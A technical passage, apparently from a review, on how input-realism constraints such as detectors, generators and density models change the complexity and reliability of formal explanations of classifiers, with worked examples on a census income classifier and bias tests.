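Five of the six entries get harder. For a tree alone, a program can test whether S is sufficient by looking at every leaf that an input matching S can reach, and the hard part is choosing S. When the detector is a network, the program must also check whether the network accepts any input that matches S but reaches a leaf with another class. This check is itself a hard problem, and the program must solve it for every S it considers.

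A linear classifier alone is even easier to explain. For a positive decision, one fixes features, starting with those whose change would lower the score most, until the score stays above the threshold even with the worst values for the rest. This shortcut fails once a detector may reject those worst values. Counting is the only problem that was already as hard without a detector.

The first row concerns the smallest sufficient set. If a subset-minimal set is enough, the deletion loop still works. When the detector is a neural network, each query in the loop is the same kind of query used to explain a neural network. Someone explaining a simple tree therefore loses the fast algorithm but does not have to solve a Σ₂ᵖ problem.

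### Why the detector sets the difficulty

The main theorem states that, under two mild conditions, explaining a classifier with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the detector. Explaining the detector means treating it as the classifier and asking the same query about it, with no constraint.

The proof is a reduction, a recipe for turning any query about a model g of the detector's type into a query about a classifier and a detector together. Given g and an input v, it builds

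- a classifier f that returns 1 for v and 0 for every other input;
- a detector φ that accepts x exactly when g(x) ≠ g(v).

A counterexample for this pair is an input x that φ accepts and f classifies differently from v. The first condition means that g(x) ≠ g(v). The second means that x is not v, which follows from the first. The pair therefore has the same counterexamples as g alone, and all three queries have the same answers for both. An algorithm that could quickly explain such simple classifiers when paired with a detector could also quickly explain g.

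As a small test, let g be the earlier majority vote of a, b and c, with v = (1, 1, 0). The new detector accepts the four inputs with at most one yes vote, and the new classifier returns 1 only for (1, 1, 0). Fixing a and b leaves the completions (1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). The detector rejects both, so {a, b} is sufficient. Freeing b allows (1, 0, 0), which the detector accepts and the classifier assigns to class 0. The explanation is therefore {a, b}, as it is for g, even though the new classifier depends on all three votes.

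The detector type must be able to express the negation of any of its models, since the recipe sets φ to either g or its negation. The classifier type must be able to single out one input. The theorem as printed assigns these conditions the other way round, but the surrounding text, the appendix's definitions and the proof all require them as given here. The mix-up does not affect the table, because trees, linear classifiers and neural networks meet both conditions. For example, swapping the classes at a tree's leaves negates it, and a linear classifier can single out (1, 1, 0) with the test a + b − c > 1.5.

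Amir and colleagues prove the result not only for these three queries but for any query that uses f and φ only to check whether an accepted input has a different class from v, including counting queries. They also prove the more obvious result that explaining with a detector is at least as hard as explaining the classifier alone, provided the detector type includes a model that accepts every input.

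If either model is a neural network, these lower bounds are exact, meaning that the query is complete for the same class as explaining a network alone. This is because a polynomial-size network can reproduce any function of yes/no features that a program can compute in polynomial time, so a network is already as hard to explain as any such combination. Adding a neural detector to a neural classifier therefore doesn't change the complexity class, though the problem the solver receives is larger.

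### Absorbing a detector of the same kind

When the classifier and the detector are models of the same type, one can sometimes merge them into a single model and explain that model without a constraint. Amir and colleagues call a type of model self-aligned if a classifier and a detector of that type can always be merged efficiently in this way. They merge models as Gorji and Rubin merge logical formulas, using "φ implies f" for a positive decision and "φ and f" for a negative one.

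A neural network can express "φ implies f" as "not φ, or f". One negates the detector φ by reversing the signs in its last layer, places it beside f, and adds an output unit that returns 1 if either the negated detector or f does. The merged network is about as large as the two together. Since networks can express "not" and "or", they can also express "and".

Trees can also represent "φ implies f", but with a larger increase in size. To build the combined tree, one takes the detector's tree, turns every rejecting leaf into a 1 and replaces every accepting leaf with a copy of the classifier's tree. If a copy tests a feature already tested on the path above it, one can remove that test and the branch that no input reaches. A detector with 30 accepting leaves and a classifier with 40 leaves give at most 1,200 leaves plus the rejecting ones. The combined tree's size is polynomial in the sizes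 of the two trees, so the fast algorithms for trees still work.

Amir and colleagues claim the same for free binary decision diagrams, the more general model they use to represent trees, in which separate branches may rejoin. This conflicts with *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (2011), which shows that no polynomial-time method can combine two such diagrams with "and" unless P = NP. The argument seems to fail at the step that removes repeated tests. Only one path leads to each node of a tree, so it is clear which tests are redundant. In a diagram, several paths may lead to the same node and require different removals, and copying the node for each path can take exponential space. The claim therefore seems to hold for trees, but not for diagrams in general.

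Linear classifiers cannot absorb a linear detector unless P = NP. Suppose five yes/no features are worth 3, 5, 8, 9 and 14 points. The classifier returns 1 for a total of at least 20, and the detector accepts a total of at least 19. The input v has all five features, for a total of 39 points. Without the detector, the smallest change that alters the class is to remove two features, such as those worth 9 and 14, which leaves 16 points. With the detector, the total must be exactly 19, because a higher total keeps the class and the detector rejects a lower one. Only 5 + 14 adds up to 19, so the other three features have to be removed.

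Finding numbers that add up to an exact target is the subset sum problem, which is NP-complete. It is manageable with small whole numbers like these, but not in general when the numbers may be very large. The classifier keeps the total from being too high, and the detector keeps it from being too low. A single linear classifier has only one threshold, so it can't do both.

The last remark leaves open whether a merger could use a cleverer linear classifier that depends on v. The complexity result rules out an efficient merger of this kind, assuming P ≠ NP. Finding the smallest change takes polynomial time for one linear classifier but is NP-complete for a linear classifier with a linear detector. An efficient merger would turn the second problem into the first, so both could be solved in polynomial time. Someone who chose a linear model because it is easy to explain may therefore lose that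 advantage with even the simplest kind of detector.

### Worst cases and actual solvers

These theorems show that explaining is hard for some combinations of classifier, detector and input. Amir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis covers only the worst case, so a particular detector may not slow a particular solver down. A constraint also removes inputs from the search, which can let the solver abandon a branch early. For example, Yu and colleagues' mined rules made abductive explanations of binarized networks faster to compute on average.

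It is doubtful whether this carries over to a neural detector. A solver can use unit propagation to draw conclusions from a mined rule early in the search. A neural detector adds its own ReLUs, and it may not exclude any inputs until the solver has decided whether many of them are active or inactive. Experiments would be needed to show whether excluding inputs saves more time than the extra ReLUs add, and *Hard to Explain* contains none.

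Running times without a detector give some idea of the difficulty. Wu and colleagues tested their program VeriX+ on a digit classifier with two convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 20 ReLUs. An explanation took 42 seconds on average, compared with 439 seconds for their earlier program, although each free pixel could change by only 5%. Much of the saving comes from freeing a whole batch of pixels at once when the solver finds no counterexample with all of them free. The same shortcut works with a detector, since fixing more features cannot create a new counterexample. But a detector that recognises realistic digits among all possible images would probably need to be much larger than this classifier.

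Approximation may not avoid the difficulty either. Amir and colleagues suggest looking for approximate detectors that make explanations easier to compute. Approximating the explanation itself looks less promising, at least for explanations based on changes to the input, which *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semi-Factual Explanations in XAI* shows are hard even to approximate under certain assumptions. Replacing the yes/no detector with a probability would not obviously make the problem easier. According to *Unifying Formal Explanations*, the probabilistic version of a sufficient set is already NP^PP-hard for classifiers written as lists of clauses. NP^PP is the class of problems that an NP-style search can solve if it can also check, at each step, whether most inputs have some property.

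### What the detector gets wrong

The proofs take φ as given, so they hold however accurate the detector is. They establish that an explanation is correct for the inputs the detector accepts, which may differ from the realistic ones. Amir and colleagues point out that detecting unrealistic inputs is difficult in theory and in practice, and that a trained detector only approximates the intended set.

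A detector that accepts unrealistic inputs has the same effect as a missing rule, in that abductive explanations stay true but may be too long, and contrastive ones may be wrong. Even a very low error rate can cancel the detector's benefit. In the 5 × 7 example, about 8.6 billion images have a white centre and a white left edge. If the detector wrongly accepts one in a million of these, around 8,600 counterexamples to {centre} remain. The solver searches systematically and needs to find only one, so the explanation goes back to two pixels. Testing the detector on a few thousand images of sampled noise would rarely reveal the problem, because usually it would wrongly accept none of them.

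If the detector rejects realistic inputs, the explanation may be false for them. Suppose someone's pen skips while drawing a 0 and leaves the left edge white. The tree misclassifies this image as 1, even though its centre is white. If the detector rejects the image as unrealistic, {centre} still counts as a proven explanation of class 0. This combination of errors is probably common, since unusual examples of a class are likely to be the rarest in both models' training data.

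An explanation can be unreliable even if the detector wrongly rejects few realistic images. If the detector rejects 1% of realistic images and the explanation matches 5% of all realistic images, the classifier could assign another class to up to a fifth of those matches. Running the classifier on held-out images that match the explanation can reveal such cases. This works for a short explanation such as {centre}, but one that fixes a hundred pixels may match no held-out images.

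Many detectors compare a score with a threshold, so users can adjust the threshold to reject fewer realistic inputs but accept more unrealistic ones, or the reverse. For abductive explanations, it seems sensible to set the threshold so that the detector accepts nearly all held-out realistic inputs, even if this makes the explanations somewhat longer.

### When the detector rejects the explained input

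A detector that rejects some realistic inputs will sometimes reject v itself. Gorji and Rubin's definition excludes this case, but Amir and colleagues' queries do not require v to satisfy φ. If v violates φ, fixing all the features gives a vacuous guarantee like the one for the man who broke a mined rule. The only completion is then v, which the detector rejects.

The deletion loop starts with all the features fixed, so its later steps can be vacuous too. We can find out whether the result is vacuous with one more query, which looks for any accepted input that agrees with v on the final S. Even if such an input exists, the explanation describes a group of images that, according to the detector, does not include v.

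Running the detector on v before explaining it takes little compute, but it is less clear what to do if the detector rejects v. A program can drop the mined rules that v breaks and keep the others, but a neural network has no separate rules to drop. One could change φ to "the detector accepts x, or x = v", which satisfies Gorji and Rubin's condition, but the detector may still reject everything similar to v, so the explanation may cover no other input. The safest choice is probably to explain v without the detector and accept a longer explanation.

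The reduction behind the main theorem also uses a detector that always rejects v, because g(v) can never differ from g(v). A sensible definition would exclude this case, but the hardness does not depend on it, at least for neural detectors. One can add v to the inputs the detector accepts, and all the answers stay the same because v is never a counterexample to its own class. The results in the table therefore hold even if v has to be realistic.

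Explanations may themselves help to identify an unrealistic v. Wu and colleagues gave their convolutional digit classifier 300 images from each of three datasets: MNIST, the handwritten digits they had trained it on; CIFAR10, colour images in ten categories; and GTSRB, traffic signs. They cropped the CIFAR10 and GTSRB images to the size of the digits and converted them to greyscale. Then they computed an explanation of each prediction, without any detector, and used the number of pixels in the explanation as a score.

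They measured the result by AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen foreign image and a randomly chosen digit in the right order. Random guessing gives 50%. Explanation size reached 93% for CIFAR10 and 98% for GTSRB, both higher than the usual baseline, the classifier's probability for its predicted class.

This was a fairly easy test because photographs and traffic signs look very different from digits. Explanation size also varies among genuine digits. On a second, fully connected digit network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correctly classified digits and 399 for misclassified ones. A detector based on size would therefore tend to reject genuine digits that the classifier is prone to misclassify, and this type of error makes constrained explanations false.

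Explanation size would also be hard to use as φ. The solver would have to compute the size of the explanation for every completion it considers, and each explanation takes many solver queries. Explanation size is better suited to a single check on v, which takes about 42 seconds on this small network.

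## Generative and density models as constraints on neural network inputs

A yes/no detector accepts or rejects each input, and the solver has to find the accepted ones. Amir and colleagues proved that this search can be very hard in the worst case. Other models of the data provide more information. A generator produces realistic inputs, so a solver can search among them directly. A density model scores how common each kind of input is, and a probability distribution gives the share of completions that keep the class. Each model leads to a different definition of a sufficient set S and relies on a different unproved assumption.

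| Model of the data | S is sufficient if | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Generator G | for all z: if G(z) agrees with v on S, then f(G(z)) = c | G can produce every realistic input |
| Density p with threshold t | for all x: if x agrees with v on S and p(x) > t, then f(x) = c | every realistic input has a density above t |
| Probability distribution | among inputs that agree with v on S, a share of at least δ receives class c | the probabilities match those in deployment |

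### Searching a generator's outputs

A generator is a neural network G that turns a short list of numbers z, called latent variables, into an input such as an image. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), G trains against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder compresses each image into a few latent variables and a decoder reconstructs the image from them. After training, the decoder alone serves as G.

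The constraint φ is then "some z produces x", and the query becomes:

find a z such that G(z) agrees with v on S, and f(G(z)) ≠ c.

If G and f are both ReLU networks, their composition is a larger ReLU network, which a solver can encode in the usual way. The values of v on S become equations at the layer that is both G's output and f's input. The added ReLUs make the query larger, but the solver has fewer input values to choose. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced an image of 128 pixels with four numbers in this way in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*.

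### Why exact agreement fails

For continuous inputs, this query is almost useless as written. Suppose images have three pixels and G has a single latent variable z between 0 and 0.5, with

G(z) = (z, 2z, 1 − z).

The image to explain is v = (0.50, 0.98, 0.52). It is very close to G(0.49) = (0.49, 0.98, 0.51), but no z produces it exactly. Fixing the first pixel requires z = 0.50, the second z = 0.49, and the third z = 0.48. No z matches any two of the pixels, so the solver finds no counterexample, and every pair of pixels vacuously qualifies as an explanation of any decision by any classifier.

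The same thing happens with larger generators. Each fixed pixel adds an equation, and with d latent variables, d + 1 equations usually have no common solution. A deletion loop would then return at most about d + 1 pixels, whatever the classifier. Pixels that G always draws the same way, such as a black border, are an exception. Replacing v with the nearest generated image removes the contradiction but doesn't help much. In the example, fixing any one pixel of G(0.49) determines z, so the guarantee covers only that image.

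The query therefore needs a tolerance ε:

find a z such that G(z) differs from v by at most ε on every feature in S, and f(G(z)) ≠ c.

With ε = 0.02, fixing the first pixel allows every z from 0.48 to 0.50. The tolerance must be at least the distance between v and the nearest generated image, which is 0.01 here. Otherwise the query has no solution when all the pixels are fixed, and the deletion loop starts from a vacuous guarantee.

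A tolerance that is too large can instead leave a decision with no explanation, which cannot happen without a tolerance. Suppose the classifier returns 1 exactly when the third pixel is above 0.51, so v receives class 1. The generated image G(0.50) = (0.50, 1.00, 0.50) is within 0.02 of v on every pixel but receives class 0. Even the set of all three pixels is then not sufficient for class 1, so the decision has no explanation.

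### A clothing classifier with and without a decoder

Verification experiments with generators need no tolerance, because they test a property of all generated images instead of explaining a single input v. *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* (Toledo, Shriver and colleagues, 2021) compared the same queries with and without a generator.

Their first network is a small classifier for FashionMNIST, a dataset of greyscale images of clothing. They tested 20 properties. One is that whenever the network classifies an image as a sneaker, it ranks "sandal" above "shirt". Ten properties have this form, and the other ten drop the condition about the predicted class, so they must hold for every image.

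The generator was the decoder of a VAE with two latent variables, each between −3 and 3, and one hidden layer of 24 units. Toledo and colleagues kept it this small so that all the solvers could process it. They also replaced the decoder's usual final sigmoid, which keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, with a function made of two ReLUs that rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.

They ran seven tools five times on each property, with a limit of one hour per run. Four were falsifiers, which search for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist. The other three were verifiers, which can do both. A falsifier called PGD found counterexamples in 85 of its 100 runs without the decoder and in 71 with it. Another, DeepFool, found them in 74 without the decoder and in 56 with it.

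Without the decoder, the falsifiers produced counterexamples that looked like random noise, and the verifiers produced ones with larger blocks of similar pixels but no recognisable object. With the decoder, most of the counterexamples resembled boots, trousers or sandals. To measure the difference, Toledo and colleagues used a larger VAE to reconstruct each counterexample 100 times and calculated the average similarity between the image and its reconstructions. The median similarity was below 0.1 without the decoder and above 0.6 with it.

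That score probably overstates how realistic the images are. It measures how well one VAE reconstructs images from another VAE trained on the same data, and VAE outputs tend to share a smooth, blurry style. The counterexamples found with the decoder tended to score higher than real test images.

Proofs matter more than counterexamples for explanations, because the deletion loop needs a proof to free a feature. No verifier proved any property over all images. With the decoder, the verifier nnenum proved the property in 25 runs. However, nnenum had failed with numerical errors on many of the queries without the decoder, and Toledo and colleagues had designed the properties so that proofs over all images were unlikely or impossible.

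The decoder had little effect on how long the tools took to find counterexamples. Every falsifier found three quarters of its counterexamples in less than 1.5 seconds each, while the slowest verifier took up to 1,444.5 seconds, or 24 minutes, for three quarters of its own. A deletion loop makes one query for each of a clothing image's 784 pixels, so at 24 minutes per query it would run for 13 days. Many queries would be faster, but the decoder in this test was very small.

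### Images the generator cannot produce

Toledo and colleagues' second network, DroNet, steers a drone. It receives images of 200 × 200 pixels, has more than 475,000 units, and predicts a steering angle and the probability of a collision. The ten properties require it not to turn sharply when it predicts a low probability of collision. The verifiers could not handle a network of this size, so Toledo and colleagues used only PGD to search for counterexamples, again with five runs per property.

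| Generator | Properties with a counterexample | Counterexamples in 50 runs | Median time per counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | 50 | 321 seconds |
| VAE decoder | 6 | 28 | 146 seconds |
| GAN | 2 | 9 | 259 seconds |

The differences in time were not statistically significant, but those in the number of properties are more worrying. Both generators learned from the same dataset, yet for at least four properties PGD found a counterexample among the VAE's images and none among the GAN's. Either the VAE produces unrealistic images that break these properties, or the GAN cannot produce realistic ones that do, or PGD missed counterexamples that the GAN can produce. A proof using the GAN would not show which of the first two explanations is correct.

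The results also depend on the size of the region allowed in the latent space. On the clothing classifier, Toledo and colleagues used a decoder with eight latent variables and varied how far each could move from zero. PGD found 25 counterexamples with a limit of 0.25 and 95 with a limit of 1.25. A smaller region, like any stricter constraint, can also shorten an explanation, whether or not the excluded images are realistic.

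Katz and colleagues tried to measure what their generator leaves out. Their controller steers a taxiing aircraft using a wing camera, and the generator produces runway images from the aircraft's position and heading plus two latent variables. They proved that, on generated images, the aircraft stays on the runway from a wide range of starting positions. If it starts anywhere on the runway, heading within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it also ends up near the centre within 16 seconds.

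To test the generator, they searched for the generated image closest to each of the 10,000 training images. They expected few exact matches, so they counted the training images that had a generated image within a chosen distance. The ε for an explanation could be set in a similar way, by choosing a tolerance within which nearly all held-out images have a generated image.

The measure exposed a serious fault in one of two simplified generators. That generator produced images of the runway only as it looks between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof based on it would not have covered images in which a dash is clearly visible. Katz and colleagues used the other generator, which stayed closer to the training images. It still often produced faulty images near the edge of its latent space, so they narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8. By their measure, this excluded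 few training images.

However, all the training images came from a flight simulator and showed the same 200 metres of runway, so a small distance to them is no evidence that the generator covers rain, darkness or another airport. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), which discusses the same approach, notes that there is no established way to model the full range of images a system might encounter.

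### A density threshold that a solver can handle

A density model assigns each input x a number p(x), which estimates how concentrated inputs are around x. The constraint φ is then p(x) > t for some threshold t. For most density models, p is a complicated nonlinear function that solvers for linear arithmetic cannot handle. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) presents a density model that avoids this problem.

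VeriFlow is a flow, an invertible network F that turns a latent point z into an input x = F(z) with the same number of features. The density of x is the density of z divided by the factor by which F stretches space around z. This factor generally varies from point to point, but VeriFlow uses layers for which it is constant, mainly additive coupling layers. Such a layer splits its input into two parts, leaves the first part unchanged and adds a function of the first part to the second. If that function is a ReLU network, the whole flow is piecewise linear.

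A flow with two features shows how this works:

x₁ = z₁ and x₂ = z₂ + |z₁|.

To invert it, one subtracts |x₁| from x₂, which gives z₂. The layer shifts points without stretching space. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and each follows a Laplace distribution, whose density falls off exponentially with the distance from zero, then

log p(x) = −|z₁| − |z₂| − log 4.

The condition p(x) > t is therefore the same as |z₁| + |z₂| < r for some radius r. With r = 2, the input (1, 1) passes because its latent point is (1, 0), which gives a sum of 1. The input (1, −1) fails because its latent point is (1, −2), which gives a sum of 3. Each radius also corresponds to a probability, and r = 2 covers 59% of the modelled distribution.

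With n features, the query is:

find a z such that |z₁| + … + |zₙ| < r, F(z) agrees with v on S, and f(F(z)) ≠ c.

The limit on the sum needs only linear inequalities, so it adds no cases for the solver to split, although the ReLUs inside F do. Unlike the generator query, this one needs no tolerance, because an invertible flow produces every input from exactly one latent point. If v = (1, 1) and S contains only x₁, the completions that pass have x₂ between 0 and 2. As long as v has a density above t, the guarantee cannot be vacuous. However, the solver has to choose as many latent variables as there are features, so the search space is larger than a generator's.

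Abu Zaid and colleagues tested VeriFlow on handwritten digits reduced to 10 × 10 pixels, with a separate flow for each digit. They checked whether a classifier is always confident when it labels an image as a 7 or an 8, and the solver found counterexamples. These were noise when the solver ran without the flow, but looked like a 7 and an 8 when the images were restricted to the densest 1% of the flow's distribution.

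They also timed how long two tools, Marabou and ERAN, took to prove that a classifier labels every generated image in a region as 0. The region was only part of the densest 1%, because one of the tools could not represent the whole set. For classifiers with up to 15 layers, both tools finished within seconds. As the region grew, however, Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a proof that ERAN finished in 20 milliseconds. ERAN is faster because it computes approximate bounds instead of splitting the problem into cases, but as a result it sometimes cannot reach an answer.

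### Dense but unrealistic

Restricting inputs to the densest 1% is useful for finding convincing counterexamples but is a poor constraint for explanations. If the flow matches the data, the restriction excludes 99% of real digits, usually including the input v to be explained. Explanations would need a much lower density threshold, one that admits perhaps 99% of the distribution.

But Abu Zaid and colleagues found that even the densest 1% contains many unrealistic images, and that solvers tend to choose them. An example with 100 latent variables from Laplace distributions shows why. In a typical sample, their absolute values add up to about 100, and the largest is about 5. The densest 1% consists of the points where the sum is below about 78. A solver can set one variable to 78 and the rest to zero. That point has a higher density than almost any real digit, but a variable almost never comes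 near 78 in training, so the flow may turn the point into anything.

To reduce the problem, Abu Zaid and colleagues changed the latent distribution so that the sum varies more from sample to sample. The largest variable in the densest 1% is then about 6 times as large as the largest one in a typical sample, instead of 15 times. But for a set that covers 99% of the distribution, the ratio is about 60, compared with 24 for the Laplace distribution, so the change probably helps less with explanations than with the counterexamples in their study. They still consider the choice of reliable density thresholds an open problem.

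As with a detector, abductive explanations can become false only if the density threshold excludes realistic inputs. Which inputs it excludes also depends on how the features are measured. If a bank records income on a logarithmic scale instead of in dollars, different applicants from the same pool can fall in the densest part of the distribution.

### No explanations under these models yet

A limited search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no work that computes abductive explanations with a generator or a density model as the constraint. The closest work changes which features an explanation fixes. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) fixes features in the output of the classifier's encoder. The guarantee then covers every input whose encoding matches on those features, including unrealistic inputs. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive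 Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) looks for the smallest sets of concepts, instead of pixels, that a vision model needs to classify a set of images correctly. Boumazouza and colleagues explain neural networks over a given region of inputs, using bounds on the networks' outputs across that region.

The necessary parts already exist. Toledo and colleagues describe how to pass the generated image through to the network's output, so that a query can refer to its pixels as well as its class. The same method could express "G(z) is within ε of v on S". The amount of computation is a likely obstacle, since a deletion loop needs hundreds of proofs on a network that now includes G.

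### Requiring the class for most completions

Under the probabilistic definition in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, which tolerates rare exceptions, S is δ-sufficient if

Pr(f(x) = c, given that x agrees with v on S) ≥ δ,

where x comes from a distribution over inputs. With δ = 1, no completion with positive probability may change the class.

The census classifier predicts a high income only for men with high hours, so it predicts one for v = (male, husband, high). If the census records 1 in 10,000 husbands with high hours as female, then {Relationship, Hours} is sufficient for this prediction with probability 0.9999. The set therefore passes as an explanation at δ = 0.999, although the classifier never uses Relationship. A hard rule against female husbands would have given the same explanation. The explanation is wrong for a female husband with high hours, since the classifier predicts a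 low income for her.

The deletion loop no longer works when exceptions are allowed, because fixing more features can then lower the probability. For example, let v be the female husband with high hours, let δ = 0.75, and suppose the classifier predicts a low income for 80% of all people.

| Fixed features | Probability of a low-income prediction |
|---|---|
| none | 0.8 |
| Relationship, Hours | 0.0001 |
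| Sex | 1 |
| Sex, Relationship, Hours | 1 |

The loop starts with all three features and tries to free Sex. The probability drops to 0.0001, so it keeps Sex. It then frees Relationship and Hours and returns {Sex}. But this set is not minimal, because the empty set also passes. Going through the features again would solve this case, but not a case where two features have to be freed together.

This makes finding a subset-minimal explanation NP-hard even for a decision tree. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) prove in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that finding the smallest probabilistic explanation of a ReLU network is NP^PP-hard, even when the inputs are continuous. Even finding a set whose size is within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the smallest is NP-hard, for n features and any ε > 0. They therefore train networks to output a small set of features with each prediction. Training includes mixed inputs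 that keep only the chosen features, so such inputs become more familiar to the network. This training encourages the sets to be sufficient but does not prove that they are.

### Probabilities counted from a dataset

Testing S is easier if the distribution is a fixed dataset. As with Cooper and Amgoud's samples, a program can count how many of the rows that agree with v on S receive class c, without using a solver. Choosing S is still hard. *Unifying Formal Explanations*, which calls this an empirical distribution, proves that finding a subset-minimal explanation of a single decision remains NP-hard for neural networks and tree ensembles.

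When δ = 1, this is Cooper and Amgoud's definition, and finding such a set takes polynomial time. Allowing a few exceptions among the rows therefore makes the problem hard.

The result is different for global explanations, which describe the classifier as a whole. For each person, one calculates the probability that someone with the same values on S receives the same class, then averages these probabilities over everyone. Suppose half the people in the census example are women and 40% of the men work high hours, so the classifier predicts a high income for 20% of people. With no features fixed, the average is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Fixing Sex gives an average of 1 for women and 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for men, so the overall average rises to 0.76. Fixing both Sex and Hours raises it to 1.

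Fixing another feature splits people into smaller groups, which can lower the probability for some of them but never lowers the average. The deletion loop therefore works again, and *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that a subset-minimal global explanation can be computed in polynomial time for any classifier under an empirical distribution. A polynomial-time algorithm can also find a global explanation whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any bounded factor for explanations of single decisions. But a global explanation describes the classifier's average behavior, so an applicant who wants to know why the bank refused her needs a local one.

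Counting rows also works poorly when few rows match. If S contains several pixels or an exact income, v may be the only matching row, and S then has probability 1 based on one input. If v is not in the dataset, there may be no matching row, which leaves the probability undefined.

Even with many matching rows, a figure such as 0.9999 is uncertain. If 1 of 10,000 matching rows is a female husband, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. The estimate also assumes that the people classified in deployment come from the same population as the dataset. If a new form causes 1 in 100 husbands to be recorded as female, the probability falls to 0.99, and {Relationship, Hours} no longer passes for δ = 0.999.

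## A false or outdated constraint: the rule that husbands are male

Any constraint, written by a person or learned by a program, may exclude an input that the classifier later receives. The census classifier, with twelve possible inputs, is small enough to trace such an error from the rule to the explanation and then to a judgement of whether the decision was fair. It predicts a high income exactly when Sex is male and Hours is high. The explained input is v = (male, husband, high), and without a constraint its only abductive explanation is {Sex, Hours}.

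Let φ be the rule "husband implies male". It excludes two of the twelve inputs, the female husband with low hours and the female husband with high hours. If the deletion loop again starts with Sex, it now runs as follows.

| Feature to free | Query: find an x that satisfies φ, with | Counterexample | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | Relationship = husband, Hours = high, f(x) = 0 | none | Sex becomes free |
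| Relationship | Hours = high, f(x) = 0 | (female, wife, high), among others | Relationship stays fixed |
| Hours | Relationship = husband, f(x) = 0 | (male, husband, low) | Hours stays fixed |

The result is {Relationship, Hours}, although f never reads Relationship. {Sex, Hours} is still an explanation, and the loop returns it if it tries Relationship before Sex. The loop frees whichever of the two it tries first, so three of the six possible orders return {Sex, Hours} and the other three return {Relationship, Hours}. Both explanations have two features, so the rule has not made the explanation any shorter.

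The rule also changes the contrastive explanations. Without it, they are {Hours} and {Sex}. With it, {Sex} becomes {Sex, Relationship}, because changing the sex to female also requires changing the relationship from husband to wife or something else.

Selecting by coverage, the set of possible inputs that match an explanation, removes the new abductive explanation, {Relationship, Hours}. It covers only v, while {Sex, Hours} covers three of the ten possible inputs. One of those three is a male wife with high hours. Adding the corresponding rule "wife implies female" would exclude that input, but {Sex, Hours} would still cover two inputs, one more than {Relationship, Hours}.

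A dataset may also yield the converse rule. Yu and colleagues extract "married and male implies husband" from their six census rows. In a dataset that contains only married people, this becomes "male implies husband". If φ contains both that rule and "husband implies male", only six inputs are possible and each of the two explanations covers only v, so coverage is no longer a reason to prefer the one that names Sex.

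### A biased decision that passes the test

The choice between the two explanations matters to an auditor checking whether the decision depended on sex. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features of v can change its class. They prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains at least one protected feature.

A decision can be biased even if its reasons don't share a protected feature. In one of their examples, a classifier admits applicants who have good grades and either passed the entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich hometown. His admission has two reasons, {grades, male} and {grades, rich hometown}. Each contains a protected feature, so the decision is biased. A woman from a poorer town with the same grades and exam result would not get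 in.

Suppose Sex is the only protected feature in the census example. Without the rule, the single explanation {Sex, Hours} contains Sex, so the decision counts as biased. With the rule, {Relationship, Hours} is an explanation and contains no protected feature, so the decision counts as unbiased.

Darwiche and Hirth proved their theorem without constraints, but it also holds with constraints if "some input" is changed to "some possible input". Suppose every possible input that differs from v only in protected features gets the same class as v. Then the unprotected features together are sufficient under φ, and a deletion loop that starts from them finds an explanation without protected features. Conversely, any such explanation guarantees the class for every possible input that differs from v only in protected features. Cooper and Bousdira's proposed criterion for a fair decision is therefore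 the same test, and it gives the same result here.

Darwiche and Hirth also have a test for the classifier as a whole. A classifier makes at least one biased decision exactly when some decision has a sufficient reason that includes a protected feature. {Sex, Hours} is still an explanation under "husband implies male", so the test still finds bias. This result is correct, because men and women who work long hours and whose relationship is "other" receive different predictions.

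The second theorem, however, does not carry over. Its proof takes an input with the wrong class and changes its protected features to match the explanation, and the result may violate φ. If φ contains both "husband implies male" and "male implies husband", no two possible inputs differ only in Sex. Under the definition, none of the classifier's decisions is then biased, although {Sex, Hours} is still an explanation and the classifier predicts a low income for every woman, however long she works.

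### Is anyone treated differently?

The defence of this verdict is that the difference harms no possible person. If every husband is male, no woman can match v in everything but sex. A second classifier could check Relationship first, predict a high income for all husbands with long hours, and use Sex only for everyone else. It would give every possible person the same prediction as the original. Gorji and Rubin's second requirement, that explanations not depend on predictions for impossible inputs, implies that the two classifiers should also have the same explanations.

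This argument is fair for explanations but weaker for bias. The women most similar to v are wives who work long hours, and the classifier predicts a low income for all of them. The test excludes them because they differ from v in two features instead of one. If the form recorded "spouse" instead of "husband" and "wife", a female spouse with long hours would differ from v only in Sex. The decision would then be biased, even though no prediction had changed.

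An auditor can make the verdict depend less on the form by also counting a feature as protected if one of its values implies someone's sex. Relationship is then a protected feature, so both explanations contain one, and the decision fails the test with or without the rule.

The defence also requires the rule to have no exceptions. Even one woman in the bank's files with long hours and "husband" under Relationship refutes {Relationship, Hours}, because the classifier predicts a low income for her. She also differs from v only in Sex, so her record makes the decision biased. {Sex, Hours} remains true. It makes no difference whether "husband" is her own description or a clerk's error, since the classifier acts on the record.

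### Four records in the census data

The real census data contain a few records of this kind. Platzer and Krchova (2022), in *Rule-adhering synthetic data*, list "husbands are male and wives are female" among the rules that the Adult dataset seems to follow, and note in a footnote that 4 of the 48,842 records break it. They do not say how many of the four are female husbands or male wives, but conclude that both seem possible, though very rare.

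They also point out that a smaller sample is less likely to include such a record. Their experiment uses 2,000 records, and a random sample of that size misses all four exceptions about 85% of the time.

A miner that accepts only rules without exceptions, like the one Yu and colleagues use, cannot return "husband implies male" if its training rows include a female husband. If the data contain only one, a random training sample of 80% of the rows will omit her one time in five. Whether the miner returns the rule, and therefore the verdict on bias, would then depend on the random split.

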